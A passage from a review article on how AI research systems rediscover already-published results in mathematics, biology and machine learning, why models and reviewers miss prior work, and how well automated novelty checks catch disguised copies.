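They also say that, in their experience, human mathematicians very rarely publish results that turn out redundant in this way. They suggest that AI does so more often on Erdős problems because many of the solutions are so simple that they wouldn't have attracted attention if a person had found them. However, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* notes that mathematicians have also wasted effort on Erdős problems that someone had already solved. Both observations can be true if people usually find the earlier solution before they publish, or never bother to publish a simple answer.

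Less than two weeks after the embarrassment over Problem 333, Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one. The mathematician Terence Tao called it a milestone and wrote that in most previous cases someone had later found a solution in the literature. He also noted that people had located similar results with similar proofs. Barreto, who is also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human arguments. On this evidence, the result is new but relies mostly on known methods, which the label "solved by AI" obscures.

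Other lists of open problems also include questions that have already been answered. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of unsolved research problems for testing AI, removed a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of problems in group theory, because the answer was already in the literature.

### A biology hypothesis that matched unpublished work

Biologists at Imperial College London had spent years investigating how pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs spread between species of bacteria. These elements can make their own protein shells but need tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to get into new cells. The biologists had found the answer but not published it when Google asked them to test its Co-Scientist system. José Penadés, who co-led the research, said in Imperial's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they decided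 to give the system the same question.

Two days later, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the biologists' own. It proposed that cf-PICIs take tails from many different phages and can therefore enter more kinds of bacteria. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the biologists' paper on the test, stresses that the answer was unpublished when they asked the question, which makes it unlikely that the system simply copied it.

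The system did have a large part of the answer, though. In March 2025, a reader commenting on Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* called the story "yet another AI lie" and quoted a report in *New Scientist*. According to that report, the material given to Co-Scientist included a 2023 paper by the same team, which described how these elements steal phage tails to spread. The biologists then thought the elements could only use tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the elements could also pick up tails floating outside it. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

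Google's account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, says that the system had minimal background information and proposed the hypothesis "independently". This is fair as far as the unpublished experiments are concerned, but it could make readers think the system started further from the answer than it did. Calling it a lie would be too strong, because Google presented the result as matching a human discovery, not as a new one. The hypothesis had not appeared in print, but it was a fairly short step from the 2023 paper, which shows how much an assessment of novelty depends on the starting point.

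### Proofs of famous problems

When AI solves a problem that many experts have worked on, an earlier solution is much less likely to have been overlooked. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture was true. An earlier published counterexample would have surprised them, and someone would probably have told the many specialists still trying to prove it.

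Later work also suggests that the result was new. Quanta Magazine reported that mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days, which they could have done much sooner if an equivalent proof had been in print for years. OpenAI published the proof with comments by nine leading mathematicians. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that if a person had submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended it without hesitation.

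In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood admires the argument but notes that the model's paper does not appropriately reference a history of closely related ideas in the literature. A proof can therefore be new as a whole and still leave out the work it builds on. Expert attention helps with this problem, because Wood and her colleagues could supply some of the missing history almost immediately.

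*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites reports of the disproof in July of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when certain functions can be reversed, and of ten further advances that OpenAI announced on August 1. Cases such as Problem 333 raise the question of how many people would have noticed if a particular problem had already been solved, though they give no reason to doubt that AI can produce new mathematics.

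### Why the cases cannot be turned into a rate

Case reports show that AI systems repeat known results, but not how often. People hear about a repetition only if someone recognises it, and the chance of that varies greatly between fields. Erdős problems have public discussion pages and volunteers who enjoy searching for old papers, while machine learning methods have neither. Park learned of the resemblance to his work only because someone told him. Machine learning may therefore have far more unnoticed cases.

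The number of papers makes repeated results even harder to notice. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people increasingly post AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read. If such a paper repeats an earlier one, probably nobody will notice.

Publicity can also make rediscovery look more common than it is, because a mistaken announcement by an OpenAI executive attracts attention while an AI proposal that is new but unremarkable does not. Failed attempts usually go unreported too. Wood points out that the unit distance proof does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

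The project by Feng and colleagues avoids some of these issues because they reported all their results. But the sample was very small. Four of its eight solutions were repeats, which gives a 95% range of 22% to 78%. The problems were also unusual. Bloom's site would already have listed any problem with an easily found solution as solved, so any published solutions that remained were bound to be obscure. The rate for other kinds of research could be much higher or lower.

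Larger collections are also hard to interpret. The counts in *From Solvers to Research* come from a register kept by volunteers, who may move a problem to a different category whenever someone finds an earlier paper. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 conjectures that researchers say they resolved with the help of AI, 14 of them connected to Erdős. It warns that the list is not a definitive count and that some of the papers may turn out to contain errors or overlap with earlier work.

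### Is it plagiarism?

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel thinks the word "plagiarism" often applies when AI work repeats known results without credit. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), he argues that a scientific paper is somebody's work, so reproducing its substance without naming the source is plagiarism by definition. He uses the term "automated plagiarism" for missing credit that results from how a model generates text, whatever the researcher using it intended. Current models generally cannot trace what they write back to its source documents, and they frequently invent references when users ask for them.

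Mossel also explains how a false claim of novelty can reach print without anybody lying. The model's output usually doesn't present the result as the model's own discovery. It includes a report that a search found nothing similar, and the user then declares the result new. On this view, asking about intent misses the problem, because the user and the model each contribute to the false claim without setting out to deceive, and the earlier author still loses the credit.

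This is a good account of how the process can go wrong, but Mossel has less evidence that it is common. He says the same output can be evidence of reasoning or of plagiarism, depending on whether the training data contains something nearly identical, and that outsiders cannot search the training data of the major commercial models. If so, outsiders usually cannot tell reasoning from plagiarism, and his expectation that much of the recent literature contains automated plagiarism is a conjecture. Even a close match in the training data would not prove that the model had used it. Mossel wants developers to publish searchable training data and researchers to publish their full conversations with the model, which would make such claims easier to test.

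The best argument against calling unacknowledged rediscovery plagiarism is that plagiarism is an accusation against a person. A program cannot be dishonest, and its user may believe the result is new. Using the same word for independent rediscovery and for stealing a colleague's idea would weaken the accusation. Plagiarism of ideas is also hard to prove. Debora Weber-Wulff, a plagiarism researcher in Berlin, told *Nature* that copied text can often be detected but that proving someone has plagiarised an idea is almost impossible.

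Users of AI are still responsible for checking its work. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in which scientists from Northwestern and the US National Institutes of Health put the onus on researchers to use generative AI responsibly and credit others properly. Feng and colleagues, who warn of "subconscious plagiarism" by AI, similarly think that mathematics papers should always be authored by humans, because only humans can take responsibility for crediting others correctly.

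The harm to the earlier author varies widely between cases. Erdős died in 1996, and the site's users restored his credit for Problem 333 within hours. The 1981 paper gained recognition for a solution its authors seem not to have known they had. A working researcher in Park's position has more to lose, since citations affect careers and a reader of the AI's paper would have no reason to look for his paper.

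Intent becomes easier to judge once someone has pointed out the earlier work. Anyone who still presents the result as new after that is plagiarising on either definition. Barreto withdrew his claim the same day, and Feng and colleagues added notes to their paper about the earlier solutions as people found them.

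## Why models repeat known work and why reviewers miss it

A published method can pass as new only if a model restates it without naming the source and reviewers fail to recognise it. Researchers have suggested several reasons for each failure and have carefully measured some of the underlying patterns, but they have seldom tested whether those patterns cause rediscovery.

### Learning methods without their sources

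An LLM learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. Each prediction slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A method described in the training papers can affect these weights, but training doesn't reward the model for recording which paper the method came from. Mossel argues that a model trained on research papers will therefore reproduce their ideas, proofs and research directions, often in new words, without giving credit. The user then can't tell whether a passage paraphrases one source, combines a few or goes beyond them all.

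The best evidence for this concerns exact text. Mossel cites experiments in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used targeted prompts to extract word-for-word passages, including rare ones, from a model's training data. He writes only "We expect the same" about ideas. This is a reasonable guess, but a copied idea is much harder to trace than copied text. A long matching passage almost has to come from the training data, but a model could arrive at a matching method by combining common techniques.

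Gupta and Pruthi provide some indirect evidence that models are poor at recalling sources. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 88.8% of the copies when given the source paper, but only 1.3% from memory. However, some of those papers may not have been in its training data, so the result doesn't prove that the model had learned the methods but couldn't recall their sources.

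Mossel also mentions tests in which models did much worse on school mathematics problems after researchers changed the names or numbers, which suggests the models were partly recalling answers. Those tests used older models, and a model that could only recall answers would not have disproved the unit distance conjecture.

A model can also repeat a paper without having seen it. The automated system that Si and colleagues built in 2026 proposed several ideas similar to those in papers from the previous three months, which were probably too recent to be in the training data. Researchers who read the same literature often think of the same next step, and models may do so too.

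Researchers need access to the training data to tell recall from coincidence. Mossel points out that IBM has released the data for its Granite models. Researchers could generate proposals with such a model, find each proposal's closest precedent in the data, and retrain the model without that paper to see whether the idea still appears. Nobody seems to have tried this with research ideas, so memorisation remains a plausible but unproven explanation for the copied methods in the 2025 audit.

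### Inventing a method compared with knowing it

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that gives some idea of how much prior knowledge helps. AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which human researchers had recently published. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

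The agents whose models had no training data on the technique did poorly, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the technique's performance gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In the full report, which has the same title, Owen (2026) describes two newer models whose training data did include the technique. They did better but did not fully solve the task either.

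This would be expected if models' best ideas often come from published work. Someone who saw only the newer models' results might have credited them with inventing a method they had read about. But the newer models may also have been better researchers, and the test covered only one technique. Giving the same model the task twice, once with a description of the technique and once without, would separate the effect of knowing the technique from the model's research ability.

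### Why an old method might get a new name

Repeated methods often appear under unfamiliar vocabulary, which memory alone does not explain. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that models may have learned to disguise existing work. A simpler possibility is that the instructions encourage renaming. The 2024 agent's instructions, for example, rule out repeating the model's earlier titles. After generating several hundred ideas on one topic, a model can probably find a new title more easily than a new method. The agent also removes near-duplicates, so a reworded repeat is more likely to survive than one with similar wording.

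Other systems use prompts that stress originality even more. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, quote one from Agent Laboratory that requires ideas to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". A model can appear to meet that requirement by choosing unusual words.

Gupta and Pruthi trained a simple classifier on the words in 2,370 titles, about half from human papers and half from AI proposals. It identified the source of 94.2% of the titles they had held back for testing. The agent therefore has recognisable habits of wording, but this result doesn't show that its unusual words disguise familiar methods. A simple experiment could test the effect of instructing the agent to be novel: researchers could generate ideas with and without that instruction and compare how many have close precedents under other names.

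### What the retrieved papers contribute

Most idea-generation agents also give the model papers to read, which could be another source of repeated methods. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 45,000 ideas from ten models on 15 machine learning topics. The models received either no papers or the titles and abstracts of eight papers chosen by one of five search strategies. The main comparison used models released in 2025 and papers from 2026, so the models could not have learned those papers in training.

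To estimate each paper's influence, they removed it from the prompt, kept the text of the finished idea fixed, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each word:

influence of a paper = average over words of JS(P, Q)

P is the model's set of probabilities for the next word with all eight papers in the prompt, and Q is the set with the paper in question removed from the prompt. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they become more different.

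The researchers did this separately for each idea's motivation, core idea, approach and plan for validation. In 79.3% of ideas, only one or two different papers were the most influential across these four parts, and in 39.5% the same paper was the most influential for all four. If the most influential paper for each part had been chosen at random from the eight, only about 10% of ideas would have had just one or two such papers.

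Some of this concentration has little to do with the papers' content. Even after Wang and colleagues shuffled the papers, the one listed first received 21.7% to 34.5% of the influence, depending on the model, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. The method also measures which papers affect an idea's wording rather than where the idea came from. The researchers did not count how many ideas repeated the method of the paper that influenced them most, so their results make copying from retrieved papers more plausible but do not show that it happens.

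Their clearest result is that ideas generated from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas generated without any papers. When the researchers pooled ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five search strategies produced 10.2% to 18.1% more diversity than using no papers. Someone who wants varied ideas should therefore supply different papers instead of asking for more ideas from the same ones. This may matter less with newer models, because supplying papers no longer increased diversity on average in the 2026 versions.

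Cutting off agents' access to the literature does not stop them from repeating known work. Prime Intellect, an AI company, suspected that its research agents had struggled to find new ideas because they focused too much on existing code submissions. It ran a new experiment without internet access, using models such as Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones. But the agents were trying to improve a measured result, so they had no particular reason to avoid a familiar method that worked.

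### Measuring how narrow AI ideas are

A model that keeps returning to a few popular ideas could easily repeat published ones. Si and colleagues found that as the 2024 agent wrote 4,000 ideas on a topic, the share that didn't repeat earlier ones fell with each batch, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off at about 200. Gupta and Pruthi's smaller run produced 138 distinct ideas in 500 attempts, so eight times as many attempts yielded only about 45% more.

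These counts do not show whether AI ideas are narrower than human ones, because no researcher has written 4,000 ideas on one topic. Gupta and Pruthi therefore compared 100 human and up to 100 AI titles on each of 12 topics. They converted the titles into vectors and calculated the average squared distance from the centre of each group. The AI average was 0.76 times the human average, even though the agent had already removed near-duplicates. Because the distances are squared, the typical AI title was only about 13% closer to the centre. The comparison also covers only titles, which contain little information about methods.

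Three studies from 2026 make larger comparisons. Tang and Yang generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from medicine to sociology. They combined five idea-generation methods, four of which could search the literature, with five models. Each run started from five related papers.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 papers from leading machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications* and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They then asked nine models for a new idea based on each set of earlier works. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, classified the motivation and method of every human and AI idea.

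*IdeaTaste* instead tests whether AI systems choose the same research as people. Its developers built agents on six models and gave them the literature from four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. They compared more than 90,000 proposals from the agents with the papers researchers published in 2026, and used the agreement among those papers as the human baseline.

| Study | Measure | AI | Human |
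|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Yang | Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Tang and Yang | Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Chen and colleagues | Ideas motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work | 47.1% to 64.2% | 12.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Methods that mainly combine or unify existing ones | 22.5% to 38.7% | 5.1% |
| *IdeaTaste* | Agreement with the ideas in 2026 papers, relative to the human level | 18% | 100% |

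The difference in distance between ideas is small, at 7.5%, but it appeared in all 12 scientific fields except mathematics. Using a variety of models does not remove it. Tang and Yang found an average distance of 0.570 between ideas from different models, still below the human figure. GPT-5.4, the only one of their five models without open weights, produced the narrowest set of ideas.

The larger gap in distance from the starting papers is harder to interpret. Tang and Yang represented human research with later papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers. Such a paper can cite a starting paper in passing and draw mostly on other work, whereas the agents started from all five. Some difference is therefore likely even if models depart from their sources as much as people do.

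Tang and Yang also found that only 10.5% of AI ideas had a research question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% included a method absent from them. A method only had to be missing from those five papers to count as new, so an agent could score well by applying a standard method from another paper to the same question.

The prompt may partly explain why the models connected and combined earlier work more often than the human authors did. Chen and colleagues told the models to identify research gaps across the papers supplied, which invites proposals to connect them, and the human authors had no such instruction. The difference is still large, and it matters for rediscovery because other researchers are also likely to think of combining two well-known papers. The combinations were not necessarily careless, since the classifier flagged fewer than 2% of ideas from seven of the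 nine models as superficial.

*IdeaTaste* shows that the way people run a model affects how varied its ideas are. In machine learning systems, the model K2 Horizon scored 48.6% for idea diversity when its agents chose freely, and 84.6% when they received assigned topics and could see earlier proposals. Humans scored 85.0%. But the added variety brought the ideas hardly any closer to what researchers went on to publish. The agents often chose the same problems as human researchers, but rarely the same approaches.

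An idea that nobody published in 2026 could be an overlooked opportunity, so *IdeaTaste* includes a blind review. A language model had judged which ideas matched, but 11 people with experience reviewing research did the blind review, and two of them reviewed each document. On a scale of 0 to 100, AI proposals scored 4 points below human papers for presentation and 20 points below for expected success. The gap in expected success rose to 26 points among documents with no match in the other group.

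This suggests that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas. However, the reviews were only partly blind, because reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers. If they expected less of AI work, their guesses could have lowered the scores.

These studies provide good evidence that AI ideas are more concentrated than human research in the settings tested, but much less evidence that this concentration causes rediscovery. A model could repeatedly propose an idea that nobody has published, and none of the measurements above counts how many proposals repeat an existing paper. The next step would be to search for published sources of proposals from both crowded and sparse groups of ideas. If concentration is a cause, proposals from the crowded groups should repeat published methods more often.

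### What reviewers recognise

A model may describe a known method without using its name, which makes the method harder for a reviewer to recognise. The "Semantic Resonance" proposal, for example, uses the term "resonance graph" for the weighted adjacency matrix in its source. A reviewer who remembers the earlier paper by its technical terms may not make the connection, and a search for the new phrase is unlikely to find that paper.

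This explanation fits the case well, but nobody seems to have tested it on reviewers. Researchers could describe the same published method to one group of experts in familiar terms and to another in invented terms, then compare how many in each group recognise it. New vocabulary cannot explain every miss, since The AI Scientist's novelty check passed e-fold cross-validation as novel even under its established name.

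There is better evidence that ratings depend on what the reader already knows. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists gave lower novelty scores to AI hypotheses that resembled their own.

### Scoring an idea or searching for its source

Gupta and Pruthi think the reviewers in the 2024 study missed the source of the Semantic Resonance proposal because they were assessing qualities such as novelty and feasibility and, unlike the audit's experts, had no reason to suspect copying.

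Limited time may also help explain why reviewers miss known work. The average review took 32 minutes and covered five scores, which leaves about six minutes for each, including the reading. The audit's experts often spent more than an hour on a single question.

Reviewers also had little financial reason to search for longer. They earned $25 per review, or about $47 an hour at the average speed. Searching for another half-hour would have roughly halved that rate, and they were paid the same whether or not they found a source. Si and colleagues did not test whether this affected the reviews, and many reviewers probably took part for reasons other than money.

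Reviewers linked to existing papers in 80 of the 298 reviews (27%) to explain why a method was not novel. The number who searched for earlier work may be different, because a reviewer might have remembered a paper or, like one reviewer of the Semantic Resonance proposal, searched without finding anything. A plausible explanation for why reviewers missed known work is that many checked briefly and stopped when they found nothing obvious, which is sensible when assessing a whole proposal.

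A closer match between experts and topics may help explain why the audit found more sources. Gupta and Pruthi generated proposals to suit their experts' research areas, whereas the 2024 reviewers chose from seven broad topics and rated their familiarity with them 3.7 out of 5 on average. Seniority probably does not explain the difference, since most of the 2024 reviewers were PhD students or postdocs and 69% of the audit's experts were PhD students or recent graduates.

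The audit therefore changed the instructions, the time spent and the closeness of the match at once. Its results show that a determined search by specialists can find sources that ordinary reviewers miss, but they don't show which of these changes was responsible.

An experiment could separate the effects of reviewers' time and instructions. Researchers would mix proposals with known sources and proposals for which thorough searches had found none, then randomly assign comparable experts to them. Half the experts would score novelty and half would look for a source. Within each half, some would have 30 minutes and others 90. Researchers could use the proposals without a known source to measure how often the instruction to search leads to false accusations. If the instruction matters more than time, organisers could improve reviews by changing a line on the form; otherwise, they would have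 to pay for longer reviews.

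## Controlled tests of automated novelty checks

An expert may need more than an hour to search for the source of one document, so AI research systems use automated novelty checks instead. In one controlled test, Gupta and Pruthi found that models recognised about 89% of disguised papers when they had the original to compare, but only 51% to 69% when they had to search for it. In another, Liu and colleagues found that two well-known checks caught every disguised paper they were given. However, one check also rejected 52% of ideas that researchers later pursued, and the other rejected 96%.

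### Finding the source and recognising it

A novelty check has to find the earlier paper and then recognise that it describes the same work as the proposal. A failure at either step lets the copy through, so roughly

catch rate = chance of finding the source × chance of recognising it

Gupta and Pruthi measured the two steps separately with their 480 disguised papers, 40 on each of 12 topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to plagiarise, so they used GPT-4o to write the papers and instructed it to avoid detection. They then tested how well both models could identify the copies under three conditions.

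| Condition | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Given the source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Searching Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| From memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Dividing the second row by the first suggests that Claude's searches found the source about 58% of the time and GPT-4o's about 77%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that a model recognises a source in a list of search results as easily as one given to it directly. GPT-4o had an advantage because it had written the disguises. The searches stopped after five rounds or 50 papers, half of what the 2024 agent allows, so a longer search might have found the source more often.

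Two other tools, Turnitin and OpenScholar, caught none of the 36 copies the researchers gave them. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, looks for matching text, and GPT-4o had reworded all the copies. OpenScholar's failure is more surprising because it searches 45 million papers by meaning as well as by keyword, although its developers did not build it to detect copying. The tools did little better on the AI-generated documents with confirmed sources from the expert audit. OpenScholar included the right paper among its suggestions for one document, and Turnitin found none of the sources.

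Real rediscoveries are probably harder to catch than these copies. Each copy followed a single paper, whereas an idea-generation agent may combine several. The 480 papers also came from the agent's own literature searches, so Semantic Scholar had already returned them for the same topics.

The test included no new ideas. A program that labelled every proposal a copy would have scored 100%, so the results don't measure how many new ideas a check would wrongly reject.

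### Can a better search find more sources?

Most checks search by keyword. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes the Idea Novelty Checker, which searches Semantic Scholar by keyword and also matches the whole idea against passages from papers. It keeps the 100 papers closest in meaning, and a language model ranks them by whether they share the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and area of application. Another model then compares the idea with the top ten.

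The researchers tested the system on 58 ideas that were already known, 45 of them from published papers. The full system labelled 52 as not novel (90%), but a version using only keyword search labelled just three correctly (5%).

Most of the improvement came from the final ranking. When the researchers replaced it with a ranking by general relevance, the system caught only eight ideas, even though about eight of the top ten papers stayed the same on average. A check's success may therefore depend on one or two papers, which is plausible if only one contains the method. But the drop is so large that the model's final judgments may also have been inconsistent. This test included no new ideas either, so the 90% could partly reflect a system that rejects too many ideas.

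### What happens to new ideas

Liu and colleagues tested copies and new ideas together. For the copies, they used 95 papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that first appeared online after March 2026, so the papers could not have been in the models' training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguised each paper in four ways. The easiest version only changed "we did" to "we will", and the next paraphrased everything. The third gave the work a different motivation and removed the method's name. The fourth was meant to look like an unrelated idea to a hurried reader.

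The test used 380 disguised proposals. Each check received a proposal and a pool of up to 20 papers, including the proposal's source. The researchers then removed the source from the pool and reran the check on the same proposal.

For the new ideas, the researchers had the same model generate 3,000 proposals from 30 recent papers. Another model looked for proposals with at least one contribution that appeared in papers published after March 2026 and none that appeared in the earlier papers it compared them with. The researchers used 400 of these "later-realised" ideas, with a typical pool of 174 earlier papers.

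The table shows how many proposals each check rejected. ScholarEval is a tool that scores an idea against related papers, and ClaimNov is the researchers' own check. An asterisk marks checks for which the researchers had to supply the pass/fail rule.

| Check | Copies, source in pool (of 380) | Copies, source removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
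| Filter of Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| The AI Scientist, second version* | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent* | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval* | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Subtracting the false alarm rate from the catch rate gives 95 percentage points for ClaimNov, 93 for CoI-Agent, 48 for the first AI Scientist and 4 for the filter of Si and colleagues. That filter named the right source for 379 of the 380 copies, so it could recognise a match. But it also reported false matches for nearly everything else, including 359 copies whose real source had been removed.

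The AI Scientist's check named the source in only 292 of its 380 correct rejections, even though it could list up to three papers. A researcher could not have learned whom to cite from the other 88. The check rejects an idea by default when it reaches no conclusion, which may explain some of its false alarms. When Shahid and colleagues tried its prompt on 32 ideas, it reached no conclusion on 18.

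CoI-Agent's false alarm rate is low, probably because its definition of a match is stricter and nearly requires the same idea. AutoResearchClaw has no false alarms because it compares keywords, which is less useful. It caught 90% of the copies that only changed "we did" to "we will" and none of the others.

Some of the apparent false alarms were correct rejections. Human annotators read 45 of the later-realised ideas and considered 17 of them already known. Of the other 28, the AI Scientist's check rejected 11 (39%), the filter of Si and colleagues rejected 24 (86%) and CoI-Agent rejected none. The sample was small, but the first two checks clearly reject many ideas that people consider new.

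The most important limitation is that the researchers placed the source among only 20 candidate papers. Semantic Scholar covers hundreds of millions, so most of the searching was done before the check began. The 380 cases caught by the AI Scientist's check and the 51% in Gupta and Pruthi's search test therefore measure different things.

Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools to about 200 papers for 40 of the sources. On the hardest disguises, ClaimNov caught 28 of 40, down from 35 in the smaller pools. CoI-Agent caught 35 in the larger pools, but it rejected eight of the 40 when the source was absent, compared with one for ClaimNov. Making the pools ten times as large reduced ClaimNov's catches by a fifth, so a check that searches the whole literature could miss far more.

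### Checking one claim at a time

ClaimNov first uses a small model to list a proposal's contributions as one to four claims, each labeled as a problem, method, resource or result. For each claim, it then retrieves the most similar claims of the same kind from earlier papers, usually ten when the pool is small. The model rates how far each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered).

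The ratings become numbers from 0 to 1, with e = (rating − 1) / 4. The program sorts them from highest to lowest and combines them:

coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

The claim's novelty is 1 minus its coverage. Because the weights halve each time, a single close match matters much more than several distant ones.

Liu and colleagues give an example involving a method for training AI systems by trial and error. The original paper keeps training stable by limiting the variance of the ratio between the system's new and old probabilities of taking an action. The hardest disguise presents this as "distributional control". With the original in the pool, its main claim has one match rated 4 and two rated 3. Those three alone give a coverage of

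(0.75 + 0.5/2 + 0.5/4) / 1.75 ≈ 0.64

and weaker matches reduce it to 0.61. The researchers found no reliable cutoff for such scores, so a stronger model makes the final decision. It reads the list of claims, matches and ratings, along with the abstracts of the matching papers, and decides whether any one paper does substantially what the proposal does. In this case, it rejected the disguise and named the right source. When the researchers removed the source, it passed the proposal.

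The list of claims seems to help mainly by preventing false alarms. When the same model read the eight nearest abstracts instead, it caught 373 copies rather than 367, but rejected 11.8% of the later-realised ideas, up from 1.5%. A stricter rule, which rejected a proposal if an earlier paper established any central claim, caught all 380 copies but rejected 56.8% of the later-realised ideas.

Judging claims separately also helps prevent a check from rejecting work that is only partly new. The researchers took 100 ideas that were later realised and added one published contribution to each. A good check should pass these ideas and point out the old part. ClaimNov passed 91, CoI-Agent 76, the first AI Scientist 18 and the filter of Si and colleagues none. However, ClaimNov was worse at identifying the old part, ranking its source paper first in only 25 cases.

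The results were much worse for ideas that resembled earlier work but had not been deliberately disguised. A model had matched several hundred of the 3,000 generated ideas to a paper that seemed to do the same thing. ClaimNov rejected only 72 of the 407 it processed (18%), while the version that read abstracts rejected 55%.

These matches are less certain than the planted copies, since the annotators confirmed only nine of 15, and the model that made them had read the same abstracts as the abstract-based version, which rejected more ideas. But ClaimNov also missed more existing ideas than that version when judged by the annotators' own decisions. ClaimNov rejected one of the nine ideas they considered already done, in a run with a fixed number of matches per claim, while the abstract-based version rejected seven. The abstract-based version also rejected three of the six ideas they considered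 new. Among the 45 later-realised ideas in the audit, ClaimNov rejected none of the 17 that the annotators thought were already known.

ClaimNov's 97% catch rate is therefore good evidence that it can recognise a disguised version of a single paper. A natural rediscovery may overlap less neatly with an earlier paper, and the cautious approach that prevents false alarms may also let such cases through. The test also came from the team that built ClaimNov. Its lead over CoI-Agent is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for proposals that share a source or starting paper.

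### Why a filter that removed 1% now rejects 96%

The 2024 agent's novelty and feasibility filters together removed about 1% of its proposals, but in the 2026 audit the novelty filter alone rejected 96% of the ideas that were later realised. Similarly, the AI Scientist's check labelled all 12 ideas novel in the independent trial on recommender systems but rejected half of the later-realised ideas.

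The filter rejects a proposal after a single match, a rule that makes false alarms add up. If the chance of a match is p for each of n papers, and the comparisons are independent, then

share rejected = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The audited version compared each idea with five papers, so a 96% rejection rate requires about a 47% chance of a match with each paper. The original compared each proposal with ten papers, so a 1% rejection rate requires a chance of about 0.1%. The rule of rejecting an idea after any single match therefore can't explain the difference by itself. The model must also have found matches hundreds of times more often per comparison in the audit.

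One likely reason is the change of model, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original filter to Sonnet 4.6 in the audit. The same prompt can produce very different decisions in different models. Shahid and colleagues gave two models the filter's prompt and the same ten papers for each of 32 expert-labelled ideas. GPT-4o's decisions matched the experts' labels for 78% of the ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's matched for 56%.

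The audit also used a different set of papers. The original filter had to find relevant papers on Semantic Scholar. In the audit, each idea grew out of one recent paper, and the pool consisted of earlier papers that this paper cited or that cited it. Almost all of them were closely related to the idea, so the model had many more chances to mistake a shared topic for a shared method.

Nobody seems to have run the filter with both models on the same proposals and papers, which would show how much each change contributed. Even without that test, the 1% figure suggests that the filter misses most copies. In the expert audit, 19% of newly generated proposals repeated published work after passing this filter. If the audited proposals were typical, then for every 100 proposals, the filter discarded one and let through about 19 copies. Even if the discarded proposal was a copy, the filter caught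 only one copy in 20. At the low end of the audit's range (10%), it caught at most about one in 11, still far below the 51% that Claude achieved on deliberately disguised papers.

### Small changes to the question

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* shows how much the wording of a prompt can matter. The researchers collected 154 ICLR 2026 submissions that reviewers had praised for their originality and paired each with an AI-generated idea from the same research area. They then asked six models which idea in each pair was more novel.

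One prompt stated that conference reviewers had found one idea in each pair novel and the other not. When the researchers deleted that information, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points, and its answer changed on 55.8% of the pairs. At least one of the two answers must be wrong for each of those pairs. A change that helped one model could hurt another, so developers need to retest a prompt when they switch to a newer model.

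The study also tested checks that use live searches. It compared the AI Scientist's check and the Idea Novelty Checker, both run on Semantic Scholar, with models that received only a prompt. On F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false positives, both checks scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest prompt, while costing up to 32 times as much. A newer model with unlimited web searches did no better than the strongest of the simpler judges.

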